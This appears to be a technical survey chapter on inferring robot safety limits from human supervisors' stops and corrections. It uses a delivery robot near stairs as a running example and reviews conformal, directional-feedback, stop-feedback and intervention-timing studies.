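Statisticians call the uninterrupted runs censored. In a medical trial, a patient who moves away after three years is censored, because the doctors know that the patient survived at least three years but not how long they lived. Similarly, if a run came no closer than 1.5 metres, we know that the supervisor tolerated that distance, but not what they would have done at one metre.

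To include such runs, let h(s) be the probability that the supervisor interrupts in situation s, given that they haven't done so already. A run that they interrupt at step k has probability

h(s_k) × ∏ (1 − h(s_t)), over the steps t before k,

and a run that they never interrupt has probability

∏ (1 − h(s_t)), over all its steps.

The likelihood of the whole log is the product of these terms over all runs, and the engineer looks for the h that maximizes it. If h has one value for each metre of corridor, and each run's passage through a metre counts as one step, the best values are the rates in the table. The estimate will be biased if runs end for a reason that would also have prompted an interruption. For example, the robot may have turned off because of a spill that the supervisor could also see.

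The likelihood ratios show that this log provides little evidence about the most dangerous part of the corridor. If the supervisor interrupts 60 per cent of forbidden passes and 5 per cent of permitted ones, the eight interruptions and twelve silences in the middle metre multiply the odds that this metre is forbidden by about 13,000. In the last metre, one interruption and one silence multiply the odds by only 5, which raises a prior probability of 10 per cent to 36 per cent. An engineer who knows about stairs would conclude that if 1.5 metres is too close to them, half a metre must be as well. Adding that rule to the model improves the estimate more than many more deliveries would.

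Such assumptions matter more as the limit depends on more variables. If the safe distance varies with speed, and the engineer distinguishes ten speeds, there are ten edges to find, and the total rises from five halving trials to 50. Distinguishing ten levels of load as well raises it to 500. If the trials are random instead, halving the typical gap between them takes about twice as many trials in one dimension and four times as many in two. For a quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors whose position, orientation and velocity take nine numbers to describe, it takes about 2⁹, or 512, times as many.

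### A region with a guaranteed miss rate

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, ask for less than the exact edge. They look for a region that will contain a chosen share of the policy's future failures, and they make no assumption about the shape of the true one. A person watches runs of the policy and ends each one at the moment it becomes unsafe. The software keeps the final situation from each ended run, which gives N flagged failures, and then follows these steps:

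1. For each flagged failure, measure the distance to the nearest other flagged failure.
2. Sort these N distances from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a tolerable miss rate ε, and let k be (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The kth distance in the list is the threshold r.
4. When the robot is running, raise an alarm if its situation is within r of any flagged failure.

Suppose the supervisor has stopped the delivery robot nine times, at 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.4 metres from the step. The distances from each stop to its nearest other stop, in increasing order, are 0.1 four times, 0.2 twice, then 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres. For a miss rate of 10 per cent, k is 9, so r is the ninth distance, 0.5 metres, and the alarm sounds anywhere from the step out to 2.9 metres.

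The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. Suppose the policy is about to fail a tenth time. If all ten failures come independently from the same process, nothing distinguishes the tenth from the others, so its nearest-neighbour distance is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. The chance that it is among the nine smallest is therefore at least nine in ten (ties can only raise it). Strictly, a fair ranking would recalculate the nine old distances with the tenth failure included. That could only shorten them, so leaving it out can only make r larger and the region more cautious. This shortcut lets Feldman and colleagues use every flagged failure both to draw the region and to set its size, whereas many conformal methods have to reserve some of the data for setting the size.

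The list contains only N distances, so k cannot exceed N, and the highest coverage the method can guarantee is N/(N + 1). Coverage of 90 per cent therefore requires at least 9 flagged failures, 95 per cent requires 19, and 99 per cent requires 99. A supervisor who wants to miss no more than one failure in a thousand would have to witness 999.

The guarantee also covers whole runs. A run ends at its first unsafe situation, so a run that fails without any alarm had no alarm in that situation. This happens in at most a fraction ε of failing runs. If the policy fails in a fraction β of all runs, then at most a fraction εβ of all runs fail without warning. These bounds hold on average over repeated collections of data, and the rates for a particular set of nine stops may be higher or lower.

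The guarantee on misses does not limit false alarms. An alarm that sounded all the time would miss nothing, and in the corridor example the region extends half a metre beyond the outermost stop. Feldman and colleagues subtract the distance to the nearest situation recorded in a safe run, so that a situation close to known safe ones is less likely to trigger the alarm. This keeps the guarantee on misses, and it produced fewer false alarms in their tests. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) instead sets its threshold from successful runs, which limits how often a successful run triggers an alarm but does not limit misses. This guarantee is easier to provide because successful runs are usually plentiful, but it is less useful for a staircase.

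The definition of the region also does not assume that positions closer to the stairs are worse. So with the same nine stops and a miss rate of 50 per cent, r is 0.2 metres and the region excludes the last 20 centimetres before the step, because the supervisor never let the robot get that far.

### What happened with the quadcopters

In the first simulated test, the quadcopter used model predictive control, which plans a short stretch of flight at every step and carries out only the first action. The planner had no information about four obstacles, and the quadcopter hit one on 52 per cent of runs. Feldman and colleagues set the warning system's miss rate at 20 per cent and fitted the system to 25 collisions and the safe runs. There were no collisions in 50 test flights that stopped at an alarm. The method did about as well as the best standard classifier given the same data, a random forest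 adjusted for the shortage of failures, and better than the rest.

Steering with the learned region was harder than stopping at it. At a miss rate of 10 per cent, 50 test flights with each approach gave these results:

| Use of the learned region | Collisions |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 52% |
| The planner always avoids the region | 32% |
| The planner pays a moderate penalty for entering it | 30% |
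| An alarm switches to a backup that steers towards a past safe flight | 14% |

When the planner avoided the region at all times, its flights changed and it began to hit the corners of the obstacles, which the region didn't cover. The guarantee applied to the failures of the original policy. The backup worked better because the original policy controlled the quadcopter until the first alarm, so until then the quadcopter flew as it had when the failures were recorded.

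Another test used a policy that flew through a gate using camera images. One author watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed unlikely to make it through. The software compared compressed images instead of positions. Over repeated splits of the data, the average share of failures it missed stayed below the chosen rate.

To prepare for the real flights, an author watched 100 simulated flights and flagged 52, for reasons such as passing too close above a table or going through a ladder. Feldman and colleagues then set the miss rate at 9.6 per cent to give an overall failure rate of about 5 per cent (0.096 × 0.52). In 30 real flights between six pairs of start and goal, the quadcopter avoided behaviour the author had flagged, such as going through the ladder. Its situation occasionally crossed the alarm threshold, which had not happened in simulation. Thirty flights are too few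 to confirm a 5 per cent failure rate, which also assumes that the backup rarely fails once an alarm has sounded.

Feldman and colleagues also work out how fast the guarantee weakens when the failures change. If d is the total variation distance between the old and new failures (0 if they have the same distribution, 1 if they have nothing in common), the coverage is at least

1 − ε − (N/(N + 1))(2d − d²).

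With 19 flagged failures, a miss rate of 5 per cent and a d of 0.1, the guarantee drops from 95 per cent to about 77 per cent. In the simulations, changing how often each kind of failure occurred did little harm as long as the data included every kind. When the data left out collisions on one side of the room, the alarm missed many of those collisions. An engineer who retrains the delivery robot after each batch of stops therefore has to collect new stops before relying on the original guarantee.

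*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) later used the nearest-neighbour score for human pilots as well. It sets the threshold so that the system warns early of all but a chosen share of the flights that become unsafe, and the pilot can abort when the risk reading passes the threshold.

### Cutting away candidate limits

Corrections go further if the engineer is willing to assume a form for the limit. In Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, the robot also uses model predictive control, and a motion is permitted if

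φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + … + θᵣφᵣ ≤ 0.

The engineer chooses the φs, which are features of the planned motion, and the robot has to find the r weights θ. It starts with a large box of possible weights. The person corrects the robot with a direction, such as "left" or "down", and the strength of the push doesn't matter.

If the method's assumptions hold, each correction gives two facts about the true weights. First, the person pushes, on average, towards a motion that is better under the true limit, given both the task and the distance from the edge. Second, the robot's planned motion was still permitted when they pushed, since a correction after a crash would be useless. Both facts are linear inequalities in θ, so each removes part of the remaining set with a flat cut. The robot always uses the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set. The cut from the push's direction passes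 through that point, so whichever way the person pushes, at most 1 − 1/r of the volume remains.

With two weights, every correction removes at least half of the candidates, much like halving on a line, but with 20 weights it may remove only a twentieth. In the worst case, shrinking the volume of the candidate set to a millionth takes 20 corrections with two weights and about 270 with 20 weights. The result with 20 weights is also much less precise, because each side of the set is still about half its former length, compared with a thousandth with two weights.

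In practice the method needed few corrections. On a simulated pendulum with two unknown weights, it took 12 corrections on average, while a method that also fitted the strength of each correction took 240. Fifteen people then taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated arm to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts at each task, with about 16 corrections per successful attempt. When they taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving, they succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts, with about seven corrections.

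The drone is also an example of missing evidence. All its targets were above the gate, so it kept drifting upwards and people mostly corrected it near the top bar. The learned limit matched the top of the gate but was wrong about the bottom. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if given a lower target, and they recommend more varied tasks so that corrections fall along the whole edge.

A mistaken correction can lead to a cut that removes the true weights, and no later cut restores them. Xie and colleagues identify such mistakes as the main cause of failure in their user studies, and suggest loosening the cuts slightly or screening out suspect corrections first. A late correction could also remove the true weights, since it breaks the assumption that the planned motion was still permitted. The method can detect one problem, a starting box that never contained the true weights, because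 the estimate then ends up against the side of the box.

### Learning danger from stops

When a supervisor has only a stop button, there is no direction to cut with. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, instead model why a person presses it. Let c(s, a) be the danger of taking action a in situation s. The probability of a stop is

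P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)]).

The sum is the future danger the supervisor expects, with later danger discounted by γ, and α sets how readily they react to it. Both γ and α describe the supervisor's caution. For example, suppose the danger is 1 at the top step and 0 elsewhere, and the supervisor expects the robot to keep going. With an α of 1 and a γ of 0.8, the chance of a stop is 10 per cent ten steps away and 55 per cent one step away. With a γ of 0.97, the chance at ten steps rises to 52 per cent.

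The agent estimates the danger from both the stops and the runs without a stop. A run without a stop has probability exp(−α × expected danger), so it enters the calculation in the same way as the censored runs above. In a simulated world with five hazards, an agent given 100 rounds of feedback collected about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback. But the teacher in that test was a program that followed the formula exactly, with the α and γ given above.

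Poletti and colleagues tested the formula by asking 100 volunteers when they would stop an agent in nine videos. They report stop times for four videos. In three of these, the typical human time was close to the formula's for at least one of several values of γ. This is modest support, since trying several values gives the formula more chances to match. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) addresses a similar problem, in which the agent must learn an unknown definition of safety from sparse feedback and work out which parts of a run were responsible for the feedback.

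### The supervisor's edge and the real one

In Poletti and colleagues' formula, doubling α and halving every danger leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The engineer therefore can't tell from stops alone whether a corridor is dangerous or the supervisor is nervous, and has to assume a value for α or measure it some other way.

The other methods depend on the supervisor too. The region that Feldman and colleagues learned for their real flights extended in front of the obstacles because the author who labelled the flights had ended them early. HG-DAgger's doubt threshold is an average of the doubt at the moments when one particular expert took the wheel. Xie and colleagues' method learns the limit the user has in mind, but it does not assume that a correction happens at the edge of the forbidden region. It stayed accurate when simulated corrections came from further away, while a method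 based on stops failed.

The simulated teacher in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) has a threshold, similar to δ in RLIF, that the paper describes as how picky the teacher is. The log from such a teacher doesn't show whether a loss just below the threshold was harmless or the teacher merely tolerated it.

If a supervisor always acts too early, or always too late, even a thousand stops will only produce a very narrow range around the wrong distance. Part of the error may come from reaction time or a deliberate safety margin, which an engineer can try to measure and correct for.

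A second supervisor can at least expose the problem. Feldman and colleagues suggest fitting a separate region to each person's stops and checking how many of the other person's stops it contains. If either region misses too many, the two people probably have different limits, and the engineer can keep the regions separate or combine them to satisfy the stricter person in each place. Even if the regions match, both supervisors may be making the same mistake, for instance because the same manager told them to keep the robot two metres from any stairs. To find out whether a shorter distance would have been safe, the engineer needs evidence from another source, such as the robot's measured braking distance with a full load.

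## Finding out why people intervene when they do

A braking test can show how close to the stairs the robot may safely drive, but not why the supervisor stepped in at 1.2 metres. Every method that infers a limit from corrections relies on some explanation of why people intervene, usually a short formula. Most of these formulas assume that people react to how bad the robot's current action is, but recent data from real supervisors suggest that they often react to something else.

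### Three formulas for a supervisor

The simplest formula is a threshold. RLIF's simulated experts, for example, usually intervene when the robot's action is worse than their own by more than a fixed amount.

A noisily rational model allows for mistakes by giving each action a in situation s a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the action's value. If turning right at the junction is worth 3 and turning left is worth 0, a supervisor at the controls turns right 95 per cent of the time. If turning left is worth 2 instead, this drops to 73 per cent, because people confuse similar options more often.

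In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık combine these ideas and add the supervisor's expectations. They imagine a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar on the edge of a worktop. A person steps in because they predict that the robot will break the jar, and they would be less likely to do so if the jar were plastic. The prediction matters because a supervisor usually has to act before seeing the robot's next move. For a supervisor who would choose action a, the formula is

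P(intervene) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c).

E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions the supervisor expects from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50 per cent, 1 into 84 per cent and −1 into 16 per cent. Statisticians call this a probit model. With the values 3 and 0 at the junction, a supervisor who would turn right intervenes with these probabilities:

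| What the supervisor expects | Easy to intervene (c = 1) | Harder to intervene (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot will turn left | 98% | 84% |
| Either turn is equally likely | 69% | 31% |
| The robot will turn right | 16% | 2% |

The left turn is equally bad in every cell. The supervisor's threshold for intervening changes because of awkward controls or a wrong guess about the robot, but the forbidden region stays the same.

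The software can train a policy without being given the values or the supervisor's expectations in advance. In the noisily rational model, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, so the software can calculate it from the policy it is training. It trains that policy together with a second network that represents what the supervisor expects, so that the formula fits both the times in the log when the supervisor intervened and the times when they did not.

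The policy reached 80 per cent success at fitting an eight-sided block through a hole with a real robot arm, after four rounds of three runs each. Korkmaz and Bıyık's method also beat or matched earlier methods in simulation, but their own formula generated the interventions there, which gave the method an advantage. The formula was better tested when ten people supervised the real arm, controlling it for 30 to 40 per cent of the time. It predicted their interventions better than both a rule that never predicted one and a neural network trained on the earlier rounds.

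The formula depends only on the current situation, although people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. It also assumes that supervisors have an accurate idea of what the robot will do. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge both limitations.

### Stalls and setbacks

*Q-OIL* examines whether people intervene in response to the robot's current action. Eight participants, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three pick-and-place tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps. The researchers trained a reference policy and value function for each task to score every situation and action.

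The researchers divided the value of the robot's action by the value of the best action in the same situation. This ratio was nearly the same whether or not the person intervened. Progress, measured as the change in the situation's value over the last k steps, V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}), differed much more. People tended to take over after a stretch in which the value had levelled off or fallen. This held for every participant and every task.

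For example, a delivery robot might move back and forth by the lift. Each small movement is only slightly worse than the best one available, so no single action looks like a mistake, but after ten of them the parcel is no nearer its destination.

The researchers then built a simulated supervisor that intervenes with one probability when progress falls below a threshold and another otherwise. The best fit used a window of nine steps and a threshold of −0.158. Because the threshold is negative, the value must fall, not just stop rising, to cross it. In these tasks the value is roughly 0.99 to the power of the number of steps remaining, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.64 means that the arm was about 22 steps from success and is now about 44. The paper describes this pattern as stagnation, but a fall that large seems more likely to come from the robot dropping an object than from it moving slowly.

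On held-out data, the progress rule predicted interventions better than a rule based on the current action, but neither was accurate:

| Rule | Alarms that matched an intervention | Interventions it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Progress is poor | 17.5% | 60.6% |

In 1,000 moments with about 84 interventions, the progress rule would raise about 290 alarms and catch 51 of the interventions. Its alarms multiply the odds of an intervention by about 2.3, compared with 1.4 for the rule based on the current action. The paper also describes the data used to tune the progress rule as held-out, so the test may not have been fully independent.

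The setting may have favoured progress as an explanation. If participants were instructed to step in when the robot was failing or too slow, the finding partly reflects those instructions. The tasks also contained nothing dangerous, so delay and failure were the main things to object to. The study is good evidence that the usual formulas can fail, but it included only eight people, all used to operating robots, so it is weak evidence about supervisors in general.

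The corrections were often poor. By the reference value function's estimate, the average human action during a takeover left the arm 3.16 times as many steps from success as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for actions in full demonstrations. These ratios can be large near the goal, where a few wasted steps are many relative to the number remaining. About 30 per cent of takeovers left the arm further from success than before. Some corrections differed from the finished policy because people preferred another way of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the other side.

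An inaccurate simulated supervisor can lead researchers to choose the wrong learning method. Four people supervised the training of six methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success. They then repeated the training with three simulated supervisors. The one that responded to progress produced the same ranking as the people did, while the random one and the one that responded to poor actions did not. A random ranking of six methods would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching. However, two of the six were versions of the paper's own method, and each person supervised each method only once per task, so the human ranking may be unstable.

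The paper's learning method treats corrections as suggestions about where to explore. It adds a small bonus b to the reward for every step that the human controls. With ordinary updates the bonus would spread backwards, and the robot would learn to get stuck because a bonus usually followed. The method therefore keeps two estimates of value. One uses the task reward alone. The other, which guides the policy, has the target

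r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

for human steps and leaves out b for the rest. Suppose the task reward r is 0, b is 0.1, γ is 0.99, and the next action has a task value of 0.50. The target for the human's step is 0.595. The robot's step just before it has a target of about 0.490, calculated from the task estimate, so it gets none of the bonus.

With this method, a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50 per cent of attempts, compared with 0 per cent for the best competing method. For pouring coffee beans, the rates were 70 and 30 per cent, in only ten attempts each. The method seems useful for teaching a skill, but it can't teach a limit by itself, because it is designed to learn nothing from an intervention about the steps that led up to it.

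### Heading for the wrong place

A robot can also make steady progress towards the wrong goal. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 7,435 episodes in which 120 people supervised a real robot arm at Yale University. The arm was meant to place shapes into holes of matching colours, but some of its planned movements ended at the wrong hole or slightly off target. People could take hold of the arm and move it at any time, and they made 3,585 corrections. They believed the robot was learning from them and that its successes would increase their pay.

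Most corrections came late in the movement. Early ones made up only 6.5 per cent of the data, so the researchers did not analyse them separately.

To find out what prompted the corrections, Wang and colleagues trained a network on seven features of the arm's movement. At each moment, it estimated the probability that the person had already intervened. It predicted corrections better than the same network given only a noisily rational measure of the path's efficiency. They conclude that people respond to the history of a movement and not just its current state. But both versions of the network could use the whole path, so the comparison shows the benefit of the extra features more clearly than the benefit of history.

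The researchers then removed one feature at a time. No single feature was decisive, but predictions of late corrections got worse without the measure of path efficiency. Predictions also got worse in some tests without the measure of whether the arm was heading straight for the correct hole. Removing the distance to that hole improved most predictions.

That last result seems to conflict with *Q-OIL*, where progress mattered most. But the network still had the cosine of the angle between the arm's heading and the direction of the hole, and that cosine times the arm's speed is the rate at which the distance shrinks. People may pay more attention to whether the arm is getting closer than to how far it has left to go.

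The robots also failed in different ways. A half-trained arm in *Q-OIL* fumbled, while the Yale arm moved smoothly to the wrong hole. People presumably respond to the kind of failure they see, so an engineer would need to check whether either set of causes applies to a delivery robot.

The timing of a correction also helped to identify the person's goal. Let P(t | g) be the predicted probability of a correction at time t if the correct hole is g. Wang and colleagues combined this with where the person grasped the arm and which way they first moved it:

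P(g | timing, grasp) ∝ P(t | g)^0.8 × P(grasp | g)^0.2.

Suppose the timing is three times as likely if the shape belongs in the red hole as in the blue one, while the grasp and direction favour blue by 3 to 2. The combined odds are 3^0.8 × (2/3)^0.2, or about 2.2 to 1 in favour of red.

This was more accurate than timing or grasp alone when the analysis excluded corrections in the last tenth of the movement. When it included them, grasp alone was more accurate, because people often took hold of the arm when it was already near the correct hole. The place where the person finally let go nearly always revealed the goal, and timing added no information beyond that. A stop on the delivery robot has no such release point, so its timing may be more informative, though the study did not include stops.

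### Do people wait longer for a robot they trust?

A supervisor's opinion of the robot affects when they intervene, but findings differ on whether a better opinion leads to more or fewer interventions. The usual account is that people intervene less as they come to trust a robot. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) gives two reasons. A trusting person may not be watching, and even if they see something unexpected, they may assume that the robot has better information than they do.

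In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied why people intervene when a robot clears bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The team earned 3 points if the robot moved the glass safely, lost 9 if it broke the glass, and got 0 if the person moved it instead. If p is the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success, the expected score from letting it try is 3p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 75 per cent. The team lost no points if the robot dropped a plastic bottle, so the person had no reason to intervene, however little they trusted the robot.

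People who had little trust in the robot often stopped it from taking the glass, although it could move the glass safely. In tests with 201 people online and 20 with a real robot, people intervened significantly less often when the robot built trust by moving the bottles first. These tests measured whether people intervened, not how long they waited.

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, measured how long people waited before intervening. Twenty-seven people watched a simulated robot explore tunnels, and each could redirect it once per run. The robot moved identically for everyone until they intervened. Novices acted earlier, often because the robot had stalled or come close to an obstacle. More experienced people gave it time to solve the problem itself and acted closer to the point where the researchers had arranged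 for it to fail. However, only five participants had substantial experience, and the statistical test appears to treat each person's four interventions as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The Yale group expected the same pattern in an earlier experiment and found the opposite. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise 64 placements by the arm. The arm was on course to succeed in 75 per cent of placements for half of the participants and 25 per cent for the other half. Some participants saw direct movements, others saw movements exaggerated to reveal the destination early, and others saw misleading movements.

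| Measure | Less competent robot | More competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to correction, direct movement | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Average time to correction, exaggerated movement | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Failing placements that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successful placements that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of the competent robot and reacted to any sign that it might fall short, but gave the other robot the benefit of the doubt. The researchers did not find that people corrected the competent robot earlier when its movements were misleading. Each combination of competence and movement had only ten participants, and the timing analysis treats corrections by the same person as independent. The 2026 analysis of correction timing doesn't independently confirm the result because it cites this experiment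 as the source of its data, though it reports twice as many participants as the 2025 paper.

These error rates affect how informative a correction is. People were about 44 times as likely to correct the less competent robot on a failing placement as on a successful one (88.7 per cent against 2.0), and about 10 times as likely for the more competent robot. The absence of a correction was more informative for the more competent robot, since it divided the odds of failure by about 32, compared with 9 for the less competent one.

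The 2025 paper instead advises researchers to trust silence less when the robot is competent, because failures made up 7.1 per cent of the competent robot's uncorrected placements, compared with 4.1 per cent for the less competent one. But that difference was no longer significant once the researchers left out the first eight trials, and the shares are hard to reconcile with the rates in the table. Since 16 of the 64 placements failed and only 2.8 per cent of those failures went uncorrected, failures should make up about 1 per cent of the uncorrected placements.

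Attention may explain part of the conflict over trust. The Yale participants stood next to the arm with nothing else to do, so the experiment measured how strict people are while watching. Someone supervising several delivery robots might look at a trusted one less often but object sooner when they do look. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) models interruptions as depending on trust and on how absorbed the supervisor is in a second task. By its estimates, interrupting a robot also lowers the supervisor's trust in it, so one correction could change the timing of the next.

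The studies also differed in what people gained by waiting. Jiang and colleagues' experienced operators thought the robot might recover, whereas the Yale arm always continued to the hole it had planned to reach. Misplacing a shape did no lasting damage, so people who expected the arm to fail could wait until the last moment to correct it, which they couldn't safely do if the robot might break a wine glass.

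Participants may also have corrected the robot late to save themselves work. The less competent Yale arm needed correcting in 48 of the 64 placements, and letting it carry each shape most of the way would have left them less to do. They could have done this without intending to give the robot the benefit of the doubt. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the same people supervise a robot as it improves, with and without a second task, and with some failures they can undo and some they can't.

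An engineer shouldn't assume, without testing it, that a supervisor's threshold for intervening stays fixed as the policy improves. If the supervisor becomes stricter, stops will happen farther from the stairs and the estimated forbidden region will grow, even though the building hasn't changed. Comparing the supervisor's habits across versions of the policy would help reveal such a shift. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) calculates measures suited to this comparison for people who supervise software, including how far into a task they act and how often they hand control back.

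### When impatience looks like danger

The log records a takeover the same way whether the supervisor was frightened or bored. Suppose the delivery robot passes the lift five times and hesitates there twice, and the supervisor takes over both times to get it moving. With the invented interruption rates used earlier (60 per cent for forbidden actions and 5 per cent for permitted ones), two interruptions in five passes raise the probability that the lift is forbidden from 10 per cent to about 54 per cent. If the engineer acts on this estimate, the robot will be wrongly forbidden to use the lift. It will then make slower deliveries by other routes and probably provoke more takeovers there.

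The engineer can guard against this by calculating interruption rates separately for slow and fast passes. If the supervisor interrupts 6 of 10 slow passes by the lift but only 1 of 40 fast ones, slowness is the likely cause. If they interrupt 6 of 10 fast passes near the stairwell, the cause there is probably the location.

The two causes can still be hard to separate. A robot may slow down because it has detected a drop, and a wrong turn into a dead end reduces progress as well as safety. In those cases the engineer needs the supervisor's stated reason.

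Impatience could also lead supervisors to teach a robot that forbidden places are allowed. If they mainly notice lost progress, they may let the robot take a quick route through a forbidden corridor. Neither *Q-OIL* nor the Yale experiments can show how often this happens, because their tasks had no forbidden areas. An engineer could test a particular supervisor by showing them simulated runs in which the robot either drives quickly towards the stairs or moves slowly somewhere safe, and recording which runs they stop.

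## Adjusting for corrections that come early or late

Even a supervisor who intervenes only because of the stairs may do so too early or too late. If an engineer sets the limit where the supervisor intervened, early interventions make it too tight and late ones make it too loose.

Late takeovers also teach the robot to get out of trouble rather than avoid it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to avoid a tree but not to stay on its path, because the expert doesn't take over until just before the crash.

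### The same supervisor at three speeds

Suppose the top step is 12 metres along the corridor and the forbidden region begins at 10.0 metres. The supervisor likes to keep a margin of 1.0 metre, so they decide to stop the robot when it reaches 9.0 metres. They press the button 0.8 seconds later, and the log records the robot's position at that moment:

| Speed | Travel during the delay | Logged position | Error if the engineer takes it as the edge |
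|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.4 m | 9.4 m | Forbids 0.6 m of safe corridor |
| 1 m/s | 0.8 m | 9.8 m | Forbids 0.2 m of safe corridor |
| 2 m/s | 1.6 m | 10.6 m | Permits 0.6 m of forbidden corridor |

Even with unchanged habits, the supervisor stops a slow robot early and a fast one late. With equal numbers of stops at each speed, the average position is 9.93 metres, which is very close to the true edge only by luck. Without the fast runs the average would be 9.6 metres, and without the slow ones it would be 10.2.

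More stops at the same speeds do not remove the bias. If stops at 0.5 m/s scatter around 9.4 metres with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, the average of 900 stops has a standard error of 1 centimetre, but it is still 60 centimetres from the edge.

The engineer can learn more by plotting position against speed. In this example,

position at the stop = supervisor's threshold + delay × speed.

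The slope of the line is (10.6 − 9.4)/(2 − 0.5), or 0.8 seconds, which is the delay. The line's position at zero speed is 9.0 metres, which is the supervisor's threshold. With the same scatter, ten stops at each speed would give standard errors of about 0.09 seconds for the delay and about 12 centimetres for the threshold. The positions have to be those at the button press. If the log contains only where the robot came to rest, the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed, will inflate the slope.

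The position of the line is not enough to locate the edge. A threshold of 9.0 metres fits an edge at 10.0 metres with a margin of 1.0 metre and an edge at 9.0 metres with no margin equally well. It also fits an edge at 8.5 metres with a supervisor who always lets the robot go half a metre too far.

Even the delay becomes uncertain if the supervisor leaves a larger margin at higher speeds, as a sensible person would. Suppose they add 0.3 metres to the margin for every metre per second of speed. The stops then fall at 9.25, 9.5 and 10.0 metres, and the slope is 0.5 seconds. A supervisor with a fixed margin and a delay of 0.5 seconds would produce the same log. If the supervisor adds 0.8 metres instead, they compensate fully for their reaction time, so every stop falls at 9.0 metres and they appear to have no delay.

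The engineer now has four unknowns (the edge, the margin at zero speed, its growth with speed, and the delay), but the line supplies only two numbers. Two further measurements would settle the matter:

- **The delay.** The engineer can make an obvious hazard, such as a falling box, appear at a recorded moment in a simulated run and time the supervisor's response. This may give too short a delay, because people probably notice a falling box sooner than a robot drifting towards the stairs. If the test gives 0.8 seconds and the slope is 0.5, the margin grows by 0.3 metres for every metre per second.
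- **The margin.** The engineer can mark an edge in a simulated corridor, tell the supervisor where it is, and see how far before it they stop a very slow robot. If they stop it a metre early, the edge in the real corridor is at 9.0 + 1.0, or 10.0 metres. This assumes that they keep the same distance from a marked line as from a real staircase.

If a braking test or a building rule gives the edge directly, the engineer doesn't need the margin. They should still fit a separate line for each supervisor and each version of the policy, since the threshold may differ.

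### Moving the correction back in time

Most published methods assume, without measuring the delay, that the trouble began somewhat earlier than the correction, and they adjust the training data accordingly. Expert Intervention Learning, for example, labels the steps before a takeover as bad. *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) goes further and replaces the actions in those steps.

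In the model, the expert responds to what the car was doing an unknown number of steps earlier. In a series of images from the driving simulator, the car is already out of its lane in the first image, but the expert does not steer it back until the fourth.

A procedure called Backtracking keeps the last M steps in memory. When the expert intervenes, the software treats the action M steps earlier as good and replaces the actions in between with ones that change gradually from that action to the expert's. For example, suppose M is 4, the car was steering straight ahead (0) four steps before the intervention, and the expert steers at −0.8. If the change is linear, the software replaces the three actions in between with −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. The policy then learns to start the correction earlier than the expert did.

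This makes sense for a car that drifts slowly out of its lane, but it could fail badly when the mistake was choosing the wrong route. If a delivery robot turned left at a junction when it should have turned right, an action halfway between the two might drive it into a wall. Backtracking also requires the engineer to know how far back the last good action was, which is much the same as knowing the delay.

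Bi and colleagues also split the policy into two levels. The top level predicts a sub-goal, a list of numbers that represents the situation the car should be in k steps later, and the bottom level chooses an action to get there. During training, the correct sub-goal is the situation the car actually reached k steps later.

A sub-goal can be right even when the recorded action was wrong. Suppose the delivery robot drifts towards the left wall and the supervisor reacts late. The action logged just before the correction is "keep drifting", which the robot should not copy. But two seconds later the supervisor has brought the robot back to the middle of the corridor. A quicker supervisor would also have put it there, so "be in the middle of the corridor in two seconds" is still a good sub-goal to learn.

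A larger k gives the expert more time to react and recover, but makes it harder for the bottom level to learn which action leads to the sub-goal. Bi and colleagues tried five values of k, from 1 to 15 steps, and 5 steps worked best (1.25 seconds at four steps per second). With k at 1, the policy behaved much like one without sub-goals.

The top level needs some protection against a useless solution. If training only reduced the distance between the predicted sub-goal and the real one, the network could output the same numbers for every situation and make that distance zero. The training therefore also pushes the prediction away from a randomly chosen situation. If d₊ is the distance to the real sub-goal and d₋ the distance to the random one, the penalty is

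(exp(d₊) / (exp(d₊) + exp(d₋)))².

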